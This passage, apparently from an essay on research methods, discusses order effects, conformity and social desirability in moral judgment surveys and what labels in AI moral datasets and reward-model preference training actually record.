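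Demaree-Cotton discusses an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron that used a story about Nick, who sells Kathy a car and lies about a known defect. Participants judged versions in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated the lie as worse if Kathy was a friend than if she was a stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. She infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of giving a different answer in the other order.

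The 22% is really a minimum, because people who change in opposite directions cancel out. If shares *x* and *y* give an answer in the two orders, the share whose answer depends on order lies between

|*x* − *y*| and the smaller of *x* + *y* and 2 − *x* − *y*

For Nick's lie, that share is between 22% and 46%. It could be as high as 46% only if everyone who denied a difference in one order would have affirmed it in the other, which is hard to believe.

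Her conclusion holds even at the upper figure. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45% chance of being false. A person whose answer depends on order is wrong in only one of the two orders, so if both orders are equally common, order alone would cause errors at most 23% of the time. People who give the same answer in both orders may be wrong for other reasons, as he could reply, but framing experiments can't show how often that happens.

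Some framing effects are much larger. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about disasters, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and a riskier one had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the riskier option when the question described how many people would be saved, and 79% did when it described how many would die. Demaree-Cotton leaves out studies that ask people to choose an option rather than judge it morally, so her estimate might not include results like this one.

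Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reviews a much wider range of research. He had expected people's intuitions to vary a lot with their situation, and says he can't explain why they don't. His claim allows for some order effects, because by instability he means that people in different situations show very different patterns of intuition. The trolley results don't fit that definition, since pushing the man got a worse average rating than diverting the boxcar in either order, and only 2% of participants rated the switch as worse than the push or the drop. So order can change how many people accept the switch without changing which act most people think is worse.

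### Order in annotation

Survey participants may judge two or three cases, but an annotator may label hundreds of posts in a sitting. She may also answer several questions about each post, and their order affects her answers too. *Annotation Sensitivity* cites a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues in which annotators said whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. When the questions appeared on separate screens, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets if asked about it first and 39.3% if asked about it second. Order made less difference to offensive language, which they found in 33.8% of tweets if asked about it first and 35.4% if asked about it second.

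Annotators who see the hate speech question first may use it to object to anything nasty, while those who have already marked a tweet as offensive may reserve "hate speech" for something worse. If the first group does this only because they don't know that a question about offensiveness comes next, the difference in hate speech labels between the groups should shrink after a few tweets, once annotators have learned that both questions always appear. If the difference persists, the first answer is probably influencing the second more directly.

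The preceding item can also affect a label. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear evidence of this in three datasets. Depending on the task, annotators could be either more likely or less likely to repeat the label they had just given. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* reports that one annotator noticed the effect in her own work. After several highly subjective texts, she thought she rated the next one less subjective than she would have after more objective texts. Similarly, a rude joke may look harmless to an annotator who has just read ten racist threats.

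Standards can also drift over longer periods. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. One marked 5.6% of the 2026 examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which she labelled on a different day. Her rate stayed flat within each batch. Each annotator also unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times to 61 of them, and the other to 67.

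Task design also affects how language models label data. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Asking about offensive language and then hate speech in the same prompt raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Presenting tweets in groups of six instead of singly raised that share for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction would work for all of them. The models' estimates had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points across the designs, compared with about 3 points for human annotators, who labelled the same tweets under five designs.

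### What random order can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is to show the items in random order, so that every item has the same chance of coming early, late or after something shocking. In the study of annoying phrases, random order meant that a change in an annotator's standards affected every group of papers about equally. This made comparisons between groups more reliable than the overall rates, which still depended on when the annotator did the work.

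Random order balances the influence of earlier cases but doesn't remove it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman randomised the order of their trolley cases, and ratings of the switch case averaged 3.7 overall. People who saw it first gave it an average of 3.2, and people who saw it second gave it 4.2, so the overall average matches neither group. A researcher who wants to know what people think of the switch case on its own should use only the answers from people who saw it first. According to Otsuka, Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test did this by reporting only the first case each person judged. The drawback is that a survey of ten cases would use only a tenth of its answers.

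For annotation, it matters whether each annotator gets her own random order. Suppose the preceding items shift each rating by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If *n* annotators rate an item in separate random orders, the error in their average has a standard deviation of

σ / √*n*

If σ is half a point, averaging three annotators reduces it to 0.29, and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.1. But if they all work through the same random order, the preceding items may push everyone the same way, and hiring more annotators won't help. The annotators may also agree more, which would make the labels look better than they are. Separate orders can make annotators agree less. The Estonian dataset's creators suspect that some of the disagreement between their annotators arose because each had just read different texts.

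Someone who rates the switch case 4 after seeing the push case may be trying to be consistent, or the push case may have given her a reason to change her mind. She might also have given the switch case a 4 if she had seen it first. Averaging her answer with those of people who saw the cases in another order makes the overall result fairer, but it doesn't show which explanation is true of her.

The same limit applies when a researcher asks a model which of two acts is worse. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents every pair in both orders, which it describes as standard practice. This stops a preference for the first option from favouring either act. But a model that always picked the first option would choose each act half the time, and so would a model that ignored the order and treated the two acts as equally bad. To distinguish these models, the researcher has to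 look at the results for each order before averaging them.

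## Social desirability and guesses at what the researcher wants

A respondent's answer can depend on who will hear it as well as on which cases she has just read. Suppose Marta, who has concluded that pushing the man is permissible, answers "wrong" in a room with four other people. She may be hiding her judgment because she doesn't want to seem callous. She may have changed her mind because she heard the others say "wrong" and decided they were probably right. Or she may think the researcher hopes to show that people reject the push, and answer "wrong" to help. A cue that lets participants guess what a researcher hopes to find is called a *demand characteristic*.

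Her recorded answer is the same in each case, but it matches what she now thinks only if she has adopted the group's judgment. The remedies also differ, because anonymity helps people who are hiding something but not someone who has already heard four other answers.

### Looking warm or looking competent

People have some reason to hide a willingness to sacrifice others. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, showed American online workers two other people's answers to the footbridge case. One person refused to push because "killing people is just wrong", and the other agreed to because it is better to save five lives than one. Participants rated the person who refused as more moral and more trustworthy.

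Participants also played a trust game, in which an investor sends money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. When the game was hypothetical, participants sent 63% of their money to the person who refused to push and 40% to the person who accepted. Participants who themselves accepted pushing showed no consistent preference for either partner. If people just trusted those who agreed with them, this group would have preferred the person who accepted.

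Everett and colleagues suggest that people seem more reliable when they rule out certain acts whatever the consequences, and that refusing to push also suggests an aversion to hurting people. The entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* in FORRT's online atlas of replications records one successful replication. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) argues that this preference for deontologists has exceptions. Participants read each person's reason along with the verdict, so some of the trust may have come from the reason, which a ticked box would leave out.

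People seem to know how their answers make them look. *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) reports seven studies of this, which also form a chapter of Rom's 2017 dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*. In one study, people who refused to cause harm expected others to rate their warmth at 5.0, while those who accepted causing harm expected 3.5. Those who refused expected a slightly lower rating for competence, 4.5 compared with 4.8.

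Another study had 120 German participants, who were told that it measured either logical reasoning or emotional competency. Average acceptance of harm, on a seven-point scale, was 4.7 in the logic group and 4.1 in the emotion group. The difference is about 0.46 standard deviations, though the dissertation reports 1.70, which doesn't fit its averages. Participants may have been trying to do well on the supposed test, or the word "logical" may have led them to think about the numbers.

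To separate these explanations, Rom and Conway asked 200 American online workers to imagine interviewing for a scholarship from a foundation that wanted either good-natured, helpful scholars or skilled, ambitious ones. The final interview question was a dilemma about a vaccine, and participants gave three ratings of how appropriate the harm was.

| Rating of the harm | Foundation values warmth | Foundation values competence |
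|---|---|---|
| The answer the interviewers expect | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| The answer I would give them | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| The answer I would give privately | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The foundation's values changed the public answers by one point and barely changed the private ones. If the description had only made people think more about logic or feelings, it should have changed the private answers too. Most of the change came from people who imagined the foundation that valued warmth. Their public answers were 0.9 points less accepting of harm than their private ones. With 100 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a real effect of about half a point on the private answers.

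This is good evidence that people know which answer suits which audience, but weaker evidence that they hide their views in ordinary surveys. The interview was imaginary, and even the "private" answers went to the researchers. Participants also had to give their private and public answers on the same page, so they could easily infer that the two were supposed to differ.

Rom and Conway think self-presentation could explain some findings that psychologists have attributed to emotion or reasoning. Women may reject sacrifices more often than men because other people expect them to be warm, rather than because they respond differently to an inner conflict, as Knobe suggests. Part of the gap between the footbridge and the switch may come from how bad it looks to push someone with your own hands. Everett and colleagues' results fit this suggestion. When the man fell through a trapdoor instead,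 participants sent 67% of their money to the person who refused and 56% to the person who accepted, less than half the gap for pushing. But people may distrust someone who would push because pushing seems worse to them, and that reaction could also explain their own answers.

### Going along with a group

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after several actors had given an obviously wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. Kundu and Cummins (2013) adapted the method to moral dilemmas, which participants judged either alone or in a group of actors. Participants moved towards the actors' judgments about both permissible and impermissible acts, according to *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024).

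In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura et al. (2024) repeated the experiment over Zoom. Their 120 participants said aloud whether various acts were acceptable, either alone with the experimenter or after four actors had answered. In the eight test dilemmas, the actors all gave the answer that had been less popular in earlier research. The table shows four of these dilemmas.

| Is it acceptable to ... | Actors' answer | "Yes" without actors | "Yes" after the actors |
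|---|---|---|---|
| kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five? | Yes | 0% | 15% |
| stop a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two others from nausea? | Yes | 5% | 23% |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb? | No | 78% | 62% |
| stop a colleague from taking a coma patient's organs? | No | 70% | 60% |

The change was statistically significant in three of the four dilemmas where the actors said yes, but in only one of the four where they said no, and there only because the test was one-sided. On average, the actors raised agreement by about 15 percentage points when they said yes and lowered it by about 13 when they said no, so the difference in significance doesn't mean that "yes" was more persuasive. The rises were easier to detect because hardly anyone had said yes to begin with, which leaves less room for chance variation.

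Other research has found that people conform to some moral views more than others. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (2016), Bostyn and Roets told participants how previous participants had supposedly answered. People conformed strongly to majorities that gave deontological answers, such as refusing to sacrifice someone, but little to majorities that gave utilitarian ones. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found a similar difference when people received advice about nine sacrificial dilemmas. Concern for reputation could explain this, because people who follow a group that refuses to kill also look trustworthy, but may look cold if they follow one that accepts killing.

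The Zoom experiment is a poor test of this difference, although it classifies the pressure as "utilitarian" or "deontological". It counts "yes" as the utilitarian answer throughout, even when the question is whether it is acceptable to stop a colleague from taking a coma patient's organs, where a "yes" defends the patient.

None of these figures show whether people adopted the group's judgment or only repeated it. Asch interviewed his participants afterwards and found both. Most thought they must have misunderstood the task or didn't want to stand out, and a few seemed not to realise they had given wrong answers. On moral questions, the group's judgment can also give someone a reason to reconsider. If four sensible people accept something Marta rejects, she may have missed a consideration.

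To see whether individuals had changed their answers, Bocian and his co-authors first asked 103 people to judge privately, at home, whether people in 20 stories were good or bad. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same people again in front of three actors, who always contradicted the participants' earlier answers. The participants changed 43% of their judgments. Some of these judgments would probably have changed without any pressure, as some answers did in the kidney studies, but those studies suggest that most would not have.

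Hennig and Rebholz (2022), in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, planned a similar check on Bostyn and Roets, who had recorded judgments only after participants saw the majority's view. In the planned study, 720 people would answer before and after seeing it. Asking them again in private, some time after the group had gone, would help to distinguish people who had changed their minds from people who had gone along with the majority, because someone who returned to her original answer had probably been hiding it.

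Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, found that people conformed even about moral norms, especially when others had a strong social presence. According to Paruzel-Czachura and her co-authors, the effect disappeared when participants only read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own. But Bostyn and Roets found conformity using written percentages alone, so respondents can still conform when working at a computer.

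### Helping the researcher

Everett and colleagues worried that their participants might be trying to please them. Participants had rated both someone who would push a man off a bridge and someone who would not, so they could guess that the researchers expected different ratings. In a later study, each participant therefore saw only one of these people and played the trust game for real money. Participants sent 59% of their money to a person who would not push the man and 40% to one who would. The gap was almost as large as before, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain much of it.

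In 2018, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed a way to measure how much participants' guesses about what the researcher wants affect their answers. The researcher tells some participants that she would like a high answer and others that she would like a low one. If people respond to these open requests at least as much as to the study's usual hints, their average answer without any hints should lie between the two groups' averages.

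The same method gives limits for the difference between two cases. Suppose people rate the push 5.9 for wrongness when the researcher asks for high ratings and 5.3 when she asks for low ones. For the switch, the averages are 3.4 and 2.9. The true difference is then at least

5.3 − 3.4 = 1.9

and at most

5.9 − 2.9 = 3.0

These invented results would show that people consider the push worse, even if everyone had been trying to help the researcher hide that judgment. The method assumes that people don't do the opposite of what the researcher asks, but on moral questions some might, because a person who has just heard which answer a stranger wants may insist on her own.

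Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) found that cues about what the researcher wants barely changed the results of survey experiments. This is more reassuring for researchers who compare groups than for pollsters. A wish to please, like changing the moral word in a question, could shift every rating equally, which would alter the overall ratings that pollsters report but not the differences between groups.

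The German study, in which a sentence about the purpose of the research changed answers by 0.7 points, doesn't necessarily contradict Mummolo and Peterson. Participants who learn a researcher's hypothesis can help her but may not care to. The German participants learned that the study was testing their own abilities, which gave them a reason to care how they did.

### Questions that conceal individual answers

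Some survey methods let people answer truthfully without revealing their own view. In *randomized response*, each respondent privately rolls a die before answering a sensitive question, such as whether it is acceptable to leave a partner who becomes disabled. She must say "yes" if she rolls a one and "no" if she rolls a six, and otherwise she answers truthfully. Nobody else knows what she rolled, so a "yes" doesn't prove that she approves of leaving.

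The researcher can still work out the share of people whose true answer is "yes". If *t* is that share, the share who say "yes" is

1/6 + (2/3)*t*

If 30% say "yes", then *t* = (0.30 − 1/6)/(2/3), or 20%.

The protection is only partial. In this example, a person who says "yes" has a 56% chance of actually holding the view in question, compared with about 5% for a person who says "no". The die also adds random variation, so the researcher needs about three times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

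The method also depends on people following the die roll. Somebody who rolls a one may refuse to say "yes" to something she finds shameful. If half of those who roll a one do this, only about 22% of respondents will say "yes", and the formula will give 7.5% instead of the true 20%. The people most anxious about their reputation, whom the method is meant to reassure, are probably the most likely to refuse.

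A *list experiment* hides individual answers without a die. One group reads, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. Another group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 20% of people agree with the sensitive statement. This assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people respond to the others. Anyone who agrees with all five loses the protection, because a count of five reveals every answer.

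List experiments need far more respondents than direct questions. If the number of harmless statements people accept has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to their view of the sensitive statement, a list experiment needs about 27 times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct question answered honestly. It can still be worthwhile if people answer the direct question dishonestly, because asking that question of more people would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

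Evidence on whether these methods work is mixed. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a referendum on abortion, and compared the results with the official count. Direct questions underestimated the vote against the anti-abortion measure, while randomized response and list experiments came closer. But Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann (2018) compared online workers' reports of cheating in dice games with their actual behaviour, and found that randomized response didn't reduce misreporting.

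Unlike a vote or an act of cheating, a moral judgment usually leaves no record to check answers against. Researchers often assume instead that an indirect method has worked if more people admit to an unpopular view, but careless respondents who answer at random would also make a rare view look more common. Neither method can correct for conformity, because if Marta has adopted her neighbours' judgment, she will report it truthfully after rolling a three.

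### Annotators with something to lose

Annotators usually have more reason than survey volunteers to give the answer someone else wants. A developer may monitor their work, refuse to pay for it or stop sending them more. They may also know which company the labels are for and learn its preferences over hundreds of items. The difference is smaller for the many moral surveys that recruit online workers, who also depend on researchers to approve their work.

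Suppose a developer checks annotators with ten hidden test items and drops anyone who gives fewer than eight of the expected answers. An annotator whose honest opinion differs from the developer's on 20% of items has about a 32% chance of failing. She doesn't know which items are tests, so her safest choice is to give the developer's likely answer to all of them. This has much the same effect as paying annotators to match one another, except that she is trying to match the developer.

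In rule-applying annotation, the developer mostly wants annotators to work out what it expects. An annotator who learns how the company interprets "threat" is doing her job well, and raters in the *PAM* study could message the researchers, which was a useful way to learn the policy. In belief-survey annotation, guesses about what the developer expects would replace the opinions it is paying for. To get those opinions, the developer could check attention with factual questions, such as whether a post mentions a dog, and promise not to reject anyone for an unusual judgment.

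Mummolo and Peterson's result doesn't show how much this matters for annotators, because learning a researcher's hypothesis is different from working for a client who can withhold pay. A developer could find out by dividing annotators randomly into two groups and telling only one group who the client is. A random half of each group would be guaranteed payment whatever they answered. If the guarantee changed the labels, the developer could compare the speed and factual accuracy of annotators with and without it to see whether it had made them more candid or just less careful.

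Developers also put pressure on annotators when they show them a label suggested by an AI model. In Bocian and colleagues' second study, participants wearing virtual-reality headsets judged people's characters alongside avatars. They changed their private judgments 28% of the time, whether they believed that humans or AI controlled the avatars. Wolff found that advice from AI influenced moral choices about as much as human advice. An annotator who sees the model's answer first may therefore adopt it, and the developer could mistake her agreement for independent support. The developer could avoid this by collecting her answer before showing the suggestion, and could then also record how often the suggestion changes her mind.

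### Whether a public answer is the right one

People's public answers may be as true to their moral views as their private ones. Someone who privately enjoys a cruel joke about refugees may call it unacceptable in public because she knows she couldn't justify it to the people it mocks. If the answers will help set a rule for everyone, there is a case for asking people what they would be prepared to defend. Considered verdicts appeal partly for the same reason.

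But people may give answers in public that they couldn't defend. The people on Zoom who accepted killing a healthy patient for his organs did so in public, and at least some of them had probably followed the actors. Public answers also depend on the audience. The imaginary scholarship applicants would have defended different ratings depending on whether the interviewers valued warmth or competence, so a researcher who wants public answers has to decide which audience respondents should have in mind.

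Collecting only public answers can also prolong pluralistic ignorance, since people who are afraid to voice a common private opinion will keep thinking that few others share it. A researcher who wants defensible answers would do better to ask for public answers with reasons, and to ask separately for an anonymous opinion. If the two differ, the reasons may show whether people are defending a principle or just protecting their reputations, although people can also choose their reasons to make a good impression. In a study by Rom and Conway, participants who read about a student's answer to another dilemma rated him as warmer if he gave an emotional reason and as more competent if he gave a logical one, whichever answer he had chosen.

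## What labels in AI moral datasets and preference training record

Survey researchers can ask for a public answer with reasons and then for an anonymous opinion, but AI developers seldom collect both. Anyone who later uses their labels has to infer what the labels record from the instructions given to annotators. Those instructions vary a lot, and some datasets described as moral were built without asking anyone whether an act was wrong.

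### Crashes, rules of thumb and clear cases

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when it couldn't avoid killing someone. Each screen showed two outcomes, such as hitting the pedestrians ahead or swerving into a barrier and killing the passengers, and the visitor clicked one. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million of these decisions in 2018. Visitors judged what a machine should do, which may differ from what they would want for themselves. In a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers.

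Visitors couldn't answer that two outcomes were equally bad. Suppose they must choose whether to save an executive or a homeless person. If 80% of visitors think status is irrelevant and click at random, while 20% always save the executive, the executive survives 60% of the time. This looks like a mild general preference for executives, although four in five visitors have no preference.

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020), by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues, collected "rules of thumb" about everyday situations. A rule might be that it is rude to leave a party without saying goodbye. The paper presents these rules as descriptions of social expectations, not prescriptions, and notes that one person can hold conflicting rules about the same situation. Annotators also gave second-order beliefs by estimating how many people would agree with a rule, choosing between under 1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90% and over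 90%.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 of these rules, each rated by 50 people. The raters' estimates agreed no better than chance (Krippendorff's α = −0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). α could be this low because the estimates varied widely or because the rules were about equally popular. Suppose that for every rule, 60% of raters answered "75–90%" and the rest "over 90%". All the estimates would be within one option of each other, but α would still be about zero because the answers wouldn't distinguish one rule from another.

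Galarnyk and colleagues put the same question to 11 language models and measured how far each model's answer was from the raters' most common one. The models came closest to raters under 40, and most came closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000. Galarnyk and colleagues worry that models leave out other groups' perspectives. But the study compared the models' answers with raters' guesses about the public's views. Those guesses may differ from the raters' own values, as when a 25-year-old correctly guesses that most people disapprove of something she finds acceptable.

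ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 examples. In the commonsense morality section, annotators judged whether a character had *clearly* done something wrong, and the researchers dropped items on which annotators disagreed. Someone who suspects the character behaved badly but can see the other side should answer no. In the utilitarianism section, the labels record which of two situations would be more pleasant for the person in it. A person can make that judgment about wellbeing without thinking that pleasure decides what is right.

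Keeping only clear cases makes sense for testing whether a model knows uncontroversial rules, but high scores don't show how the model handles questions like the footbridge case. Contested items can also pass the filter. If researchers keep only items on which five annotators agree, an act that 70% of people would call wrong has about a 17% chance of being kept, and it would then look as uncontroversial as the other items.

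### Delphi and its critics

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million judgments from several datasets, including Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS. A user typed in an act and got back a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". The researchers built the training set by converting answers to different questions into a common format, so "it's wrong" could come from one worker's statement of a social expectation or from several annotators' agreement about a clear case.

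Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi's creators called their work descriptive while building a system that makes moral judgments. If a user asks whether she may skip her sister's wedding and Delphi answers "it's wrong", she gets a judgment about what to do, with no indication that it summarises what some American crowdworkers wrote. Talat and colleagues also argued that averaging crowdworkers' answers treats the majority view as ethically correct.

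Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for modelling people's moral judgments and shouldn't be used to give advice. They argued that AI systems already make morally significant choices, so declining to teach them about norms isn't neutral. They also defended learning from particular judgments by citing a 1951 paper in which Rawls starts with people's judgments about cases and looks for principles that explain them.

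The reply answers the charge that nobody should model moral judgments at all. Rawls is less helpful for defending the data, because he wanted judgments from people who had looked carefully into the facts and weren't consciously applying a principle. Workers who write a rule of thumb about a one-line situation do almost the opposite. Talat's complaint about the verdicts is also partly about wording, and a developer could easily address that part by phrasing them as claims the data might support, such as "Most of the American workers we asked would call this rude."

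### What recent datasets ask

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, a dataset of moral dilemmas in six languages. Annotators read a dilemma with two possible actions and answered the question "Which action would you choose?" Their answers are predictions of their own conduct, although Kumar and Jurgens describe them as moral decisions. Tassy and colleagues' students often said they would do things they had just called unacceptable, so a model trained on UniMoral may learn what people expect to do rather than what they think is right.

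For 194 of the 488 dilemmas in each language, annotators also explained their choice, rated the principles and factors behind it, and said whether they would consider another action. These answers could help identify people who were torn. For the other 294, annotators only picked an action.

Kumar and Jurgens report an almost even split between the actions people chose, and take it as a sign that preferences vary. If the split compares first-listed with second-listed actions across all dilemmas, it isn't evidence of that. The totals would also be equal if annotators agreed unanimously on every dilemma and the popular action was listed first half the time.

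Differences between languages can also come from translation. In one dilemma, a police officer must either arrest his cousin on weak evidence or hold off and keep investigating. The Chinese version printed in the paper translates the first option properly, but the second leaves out holding off and investigating, and says only that the real criminal may claim more victims and damage trust in the police. Kumar and Jurgens checked the translations by hand, so they may have corrected this one before annotators saw it. If they didn't, Chinese-speaking annotators had to compare arresting the cousin with a description of a risk instead of a second action.

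*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) told annotators to answer quickly from their immediate impressions, which comes close to asking for seemings. But these annotators were 12 university students who checked 200 images, and their answers weren't used for training. The human labels used for training came from *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018), which was built from 820,525 ratings by 2,716 people.

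Crone and colleagues asked people whether each image portrayed something immoral or moral, and how much it made them think about five pairs of concepts, such as fairness and cheating. Condez and colleagues combined the average ratings to label the images. For example, they labelled an image as a vice in the fairness and cheating category if it scored low for morality and high for that pair.

No rater had to make that judgment. People might find a photograph of guards beating a prisoner immoral because of the beating, and also be reminded of fair trials. The image would then get the label for cheating, although nobody thought it showed cheating. Condez and colleagues acknowledge assuming that immoral images show the vice in whichever category is relevant.

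They then trained a classifier on 2,401 of these images and used it to label 12,599 more, so 84% of the training labels are its predictions of the combined ratings. When the students checked the classifier, its agreement with their majority answers was moderate for care and harm (Cohen's kappa 0.45) and close to chance for authority (0.02). The classifier may have been wrong about authority, but the students were also answering a different question from the original raters, who never marked images directly as a virtue, a vice or neutral.

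Projects that collect public input differ in whether people answer for themselves or for everyone. For PRISM, a 2024 dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the replies, so the scores mainly record what people liked in their own conversations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a chatbot. Those votes record views on how it should behave for everybody. In 2025, OpenAI had participants rank replies both for themselves and for the world.

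Asking people to rank replies both for their own use and for the public is useful because the two rankings can reasonably differ. A nurse might want blunt answers about drug overdoses for her own work but think that a chatbot used by the whole public should be more careful. If a developer asked only which reply she preferred, the developer might apply her preference to people she would not have chosen it for.

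### How comparisons become rewards

In preference training, annotators usually compare replies without saying what they think of either. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on learning from human feedback. Researchers mostly showed annotators two replies at a time, and few let them answer that neither was good. Many researchers wanted "high-quality" text but hardly discussed whether people agree on what that is. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the field often assumes preferences are stable and universal.

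Annotator instructions also differ between preference datasets. For a 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harm, Anthropic largely let workers decide what those words meant, and for the harm data it asked them to pick the *more* harmful reply. OpenAI gave the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, written guidance on weighing helpfulness against truthfulness and harm. The first approach is closer to belief-survey annotation and the second to rule-applying annotation, but the labels from both record that an annotator chose reply A over reply B.

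A *reward model* learns to give each reply a score that predicts these records, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. If replies A and B have rewards *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ, the probability that an annotator chooses A is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))

The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70 of 100 annotators chose A over B and no other comparison affects these two rewards, the best fit makes A's reward higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

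Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her brother, who is cheating on his taxes. Reply A advises her to talk to him, and reply B advises her to report him. In one population, 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. In another, all 100 people are torn, and each would choose A 70% of the time.

| | Firm disagreement | Everyone wavers |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 70% | 70% |
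| Gap between the rewards | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| People who contradict themselves if asked twice | 0% | 42% |

A developer who asks each person once can't tell these populations apart. Repeating some comparisons, as the kidney studies did, would distinguish them.

A third reply can also help show whether people waver or consistently disagree. Suppose reply C advises her to do nothing, and B beats C by 70% to 30%, just as A beats B. The two score gaps add up to 1.69, so the formula predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time. That is right if everyone wavers in the way the formula assumes. But if the same 70 people always rank the replies A, B, C and the other 30 always rank them C, B, A, then A will beat C only 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to all three comparisons would predict about 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C, although the true figure is 70% in each case.

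The size of the gap also doesn't show how much people care. If 99% of annotators prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, the gap is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. That is more than five times the gap for the tax question, even if the 30 people who wanted her to report her brother think the other advice is disgraceful and nobody cares much about the spelling.

### What a majority vote discards

Fitting a reward model to every comparison at least keeps the 70/30 split. If a developer takes a majority vote first, the dataset records the same label as if everyone had agreed.

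A small panel's vote may not match what most people think. If 70% of people consider an act wrong, a panel of three randomly chosen annotators has a 22% chance of voting "not wrong" by majority. It also has a 37% chance of being unanimous one way or the other, so a contested question often looks settled.

Whether a larger panel helps depends on why people disagree. Suppose annotators are asked whether a post quotes a particular politician, and each independently answers correctly 70% of the time. The majority answer will be correct 78% of the time with a panel of three and about 98% of the time with a panel of 25. If they are instead asked whether the post is offensive, and 70% of people think it is, the probabilities are the same, but a larger panel only makes the label more likely to leave out the view of the other 30%.

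The loss is worse if the same people are always outvoted. If annotators split 70 to 30 on each of 1,000 posts and a different 30% disagree each time, everyone is in the majority for most posts. But if the 30% are always the same religious minority, the final labels won't include that group's view on any of the posts.

Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In Crone and colleagues' data, images that made people think more about care and harm also tended to make them think more about fairness and cheating, with a correlation of 0.58 across images. When the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each person, it averaged 0.32, and it was negative for 11% of people. A model trained on the averages would learn a stronger link between the two concerns than most of the raters showed.

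Crone and colleagues list three possible reasons for a wide spread of ratings. The image may be ambiguous, such as one that could show either a fight or a game. Individual raters may have mixed feelings about it. Or people may agree about what it shows but disagree about whether it is wrong. They think further measurements could distinguish these reasons, but they can't tell from their own data who had mixed feelings. Condez and colleagues removed images with borderline scores, and accept that combining ratings into a single label erases variation in how people interpret the images.

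Galarnyk and colleagues defend taking the most common answer because it fits the definition of a norm as a majority consensus. This works less well for their question, which asks raters what percentage of people would agree with a rule. The most common answer could be 50%, which would mean the raters largely agree that there is no consensus on the rule.

### Showing people the preferences inferred from their choices

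A developer can try to recover some of what comparisons leave out by asking people whether the model has understood them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) did this with 450 online participants, who made 20 choices between actions in everyday moral dilemmas.

A language model first suggested reasons for choosing one action or another, then grouped them into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, privacy and respect for tradition. Some participants only made choices. Others also saw, after each choice, three inferences drawn from it about what they valued. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

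For participants who only made choices, a preference model restricted to the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than one restricted to ten random directions in the data. For the other two groups, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared a model that used participants' corrections with one that used the same dimensions but only their choices. A parallel experiment with 449 people used films. Participants also compared the two models' summaries of their preferences. A positive number in the last column means the summary from the model that used corrections did better.

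| Subject and type of correction | Change in accuracy | Preference on a six-point scale |
|---|---|---|
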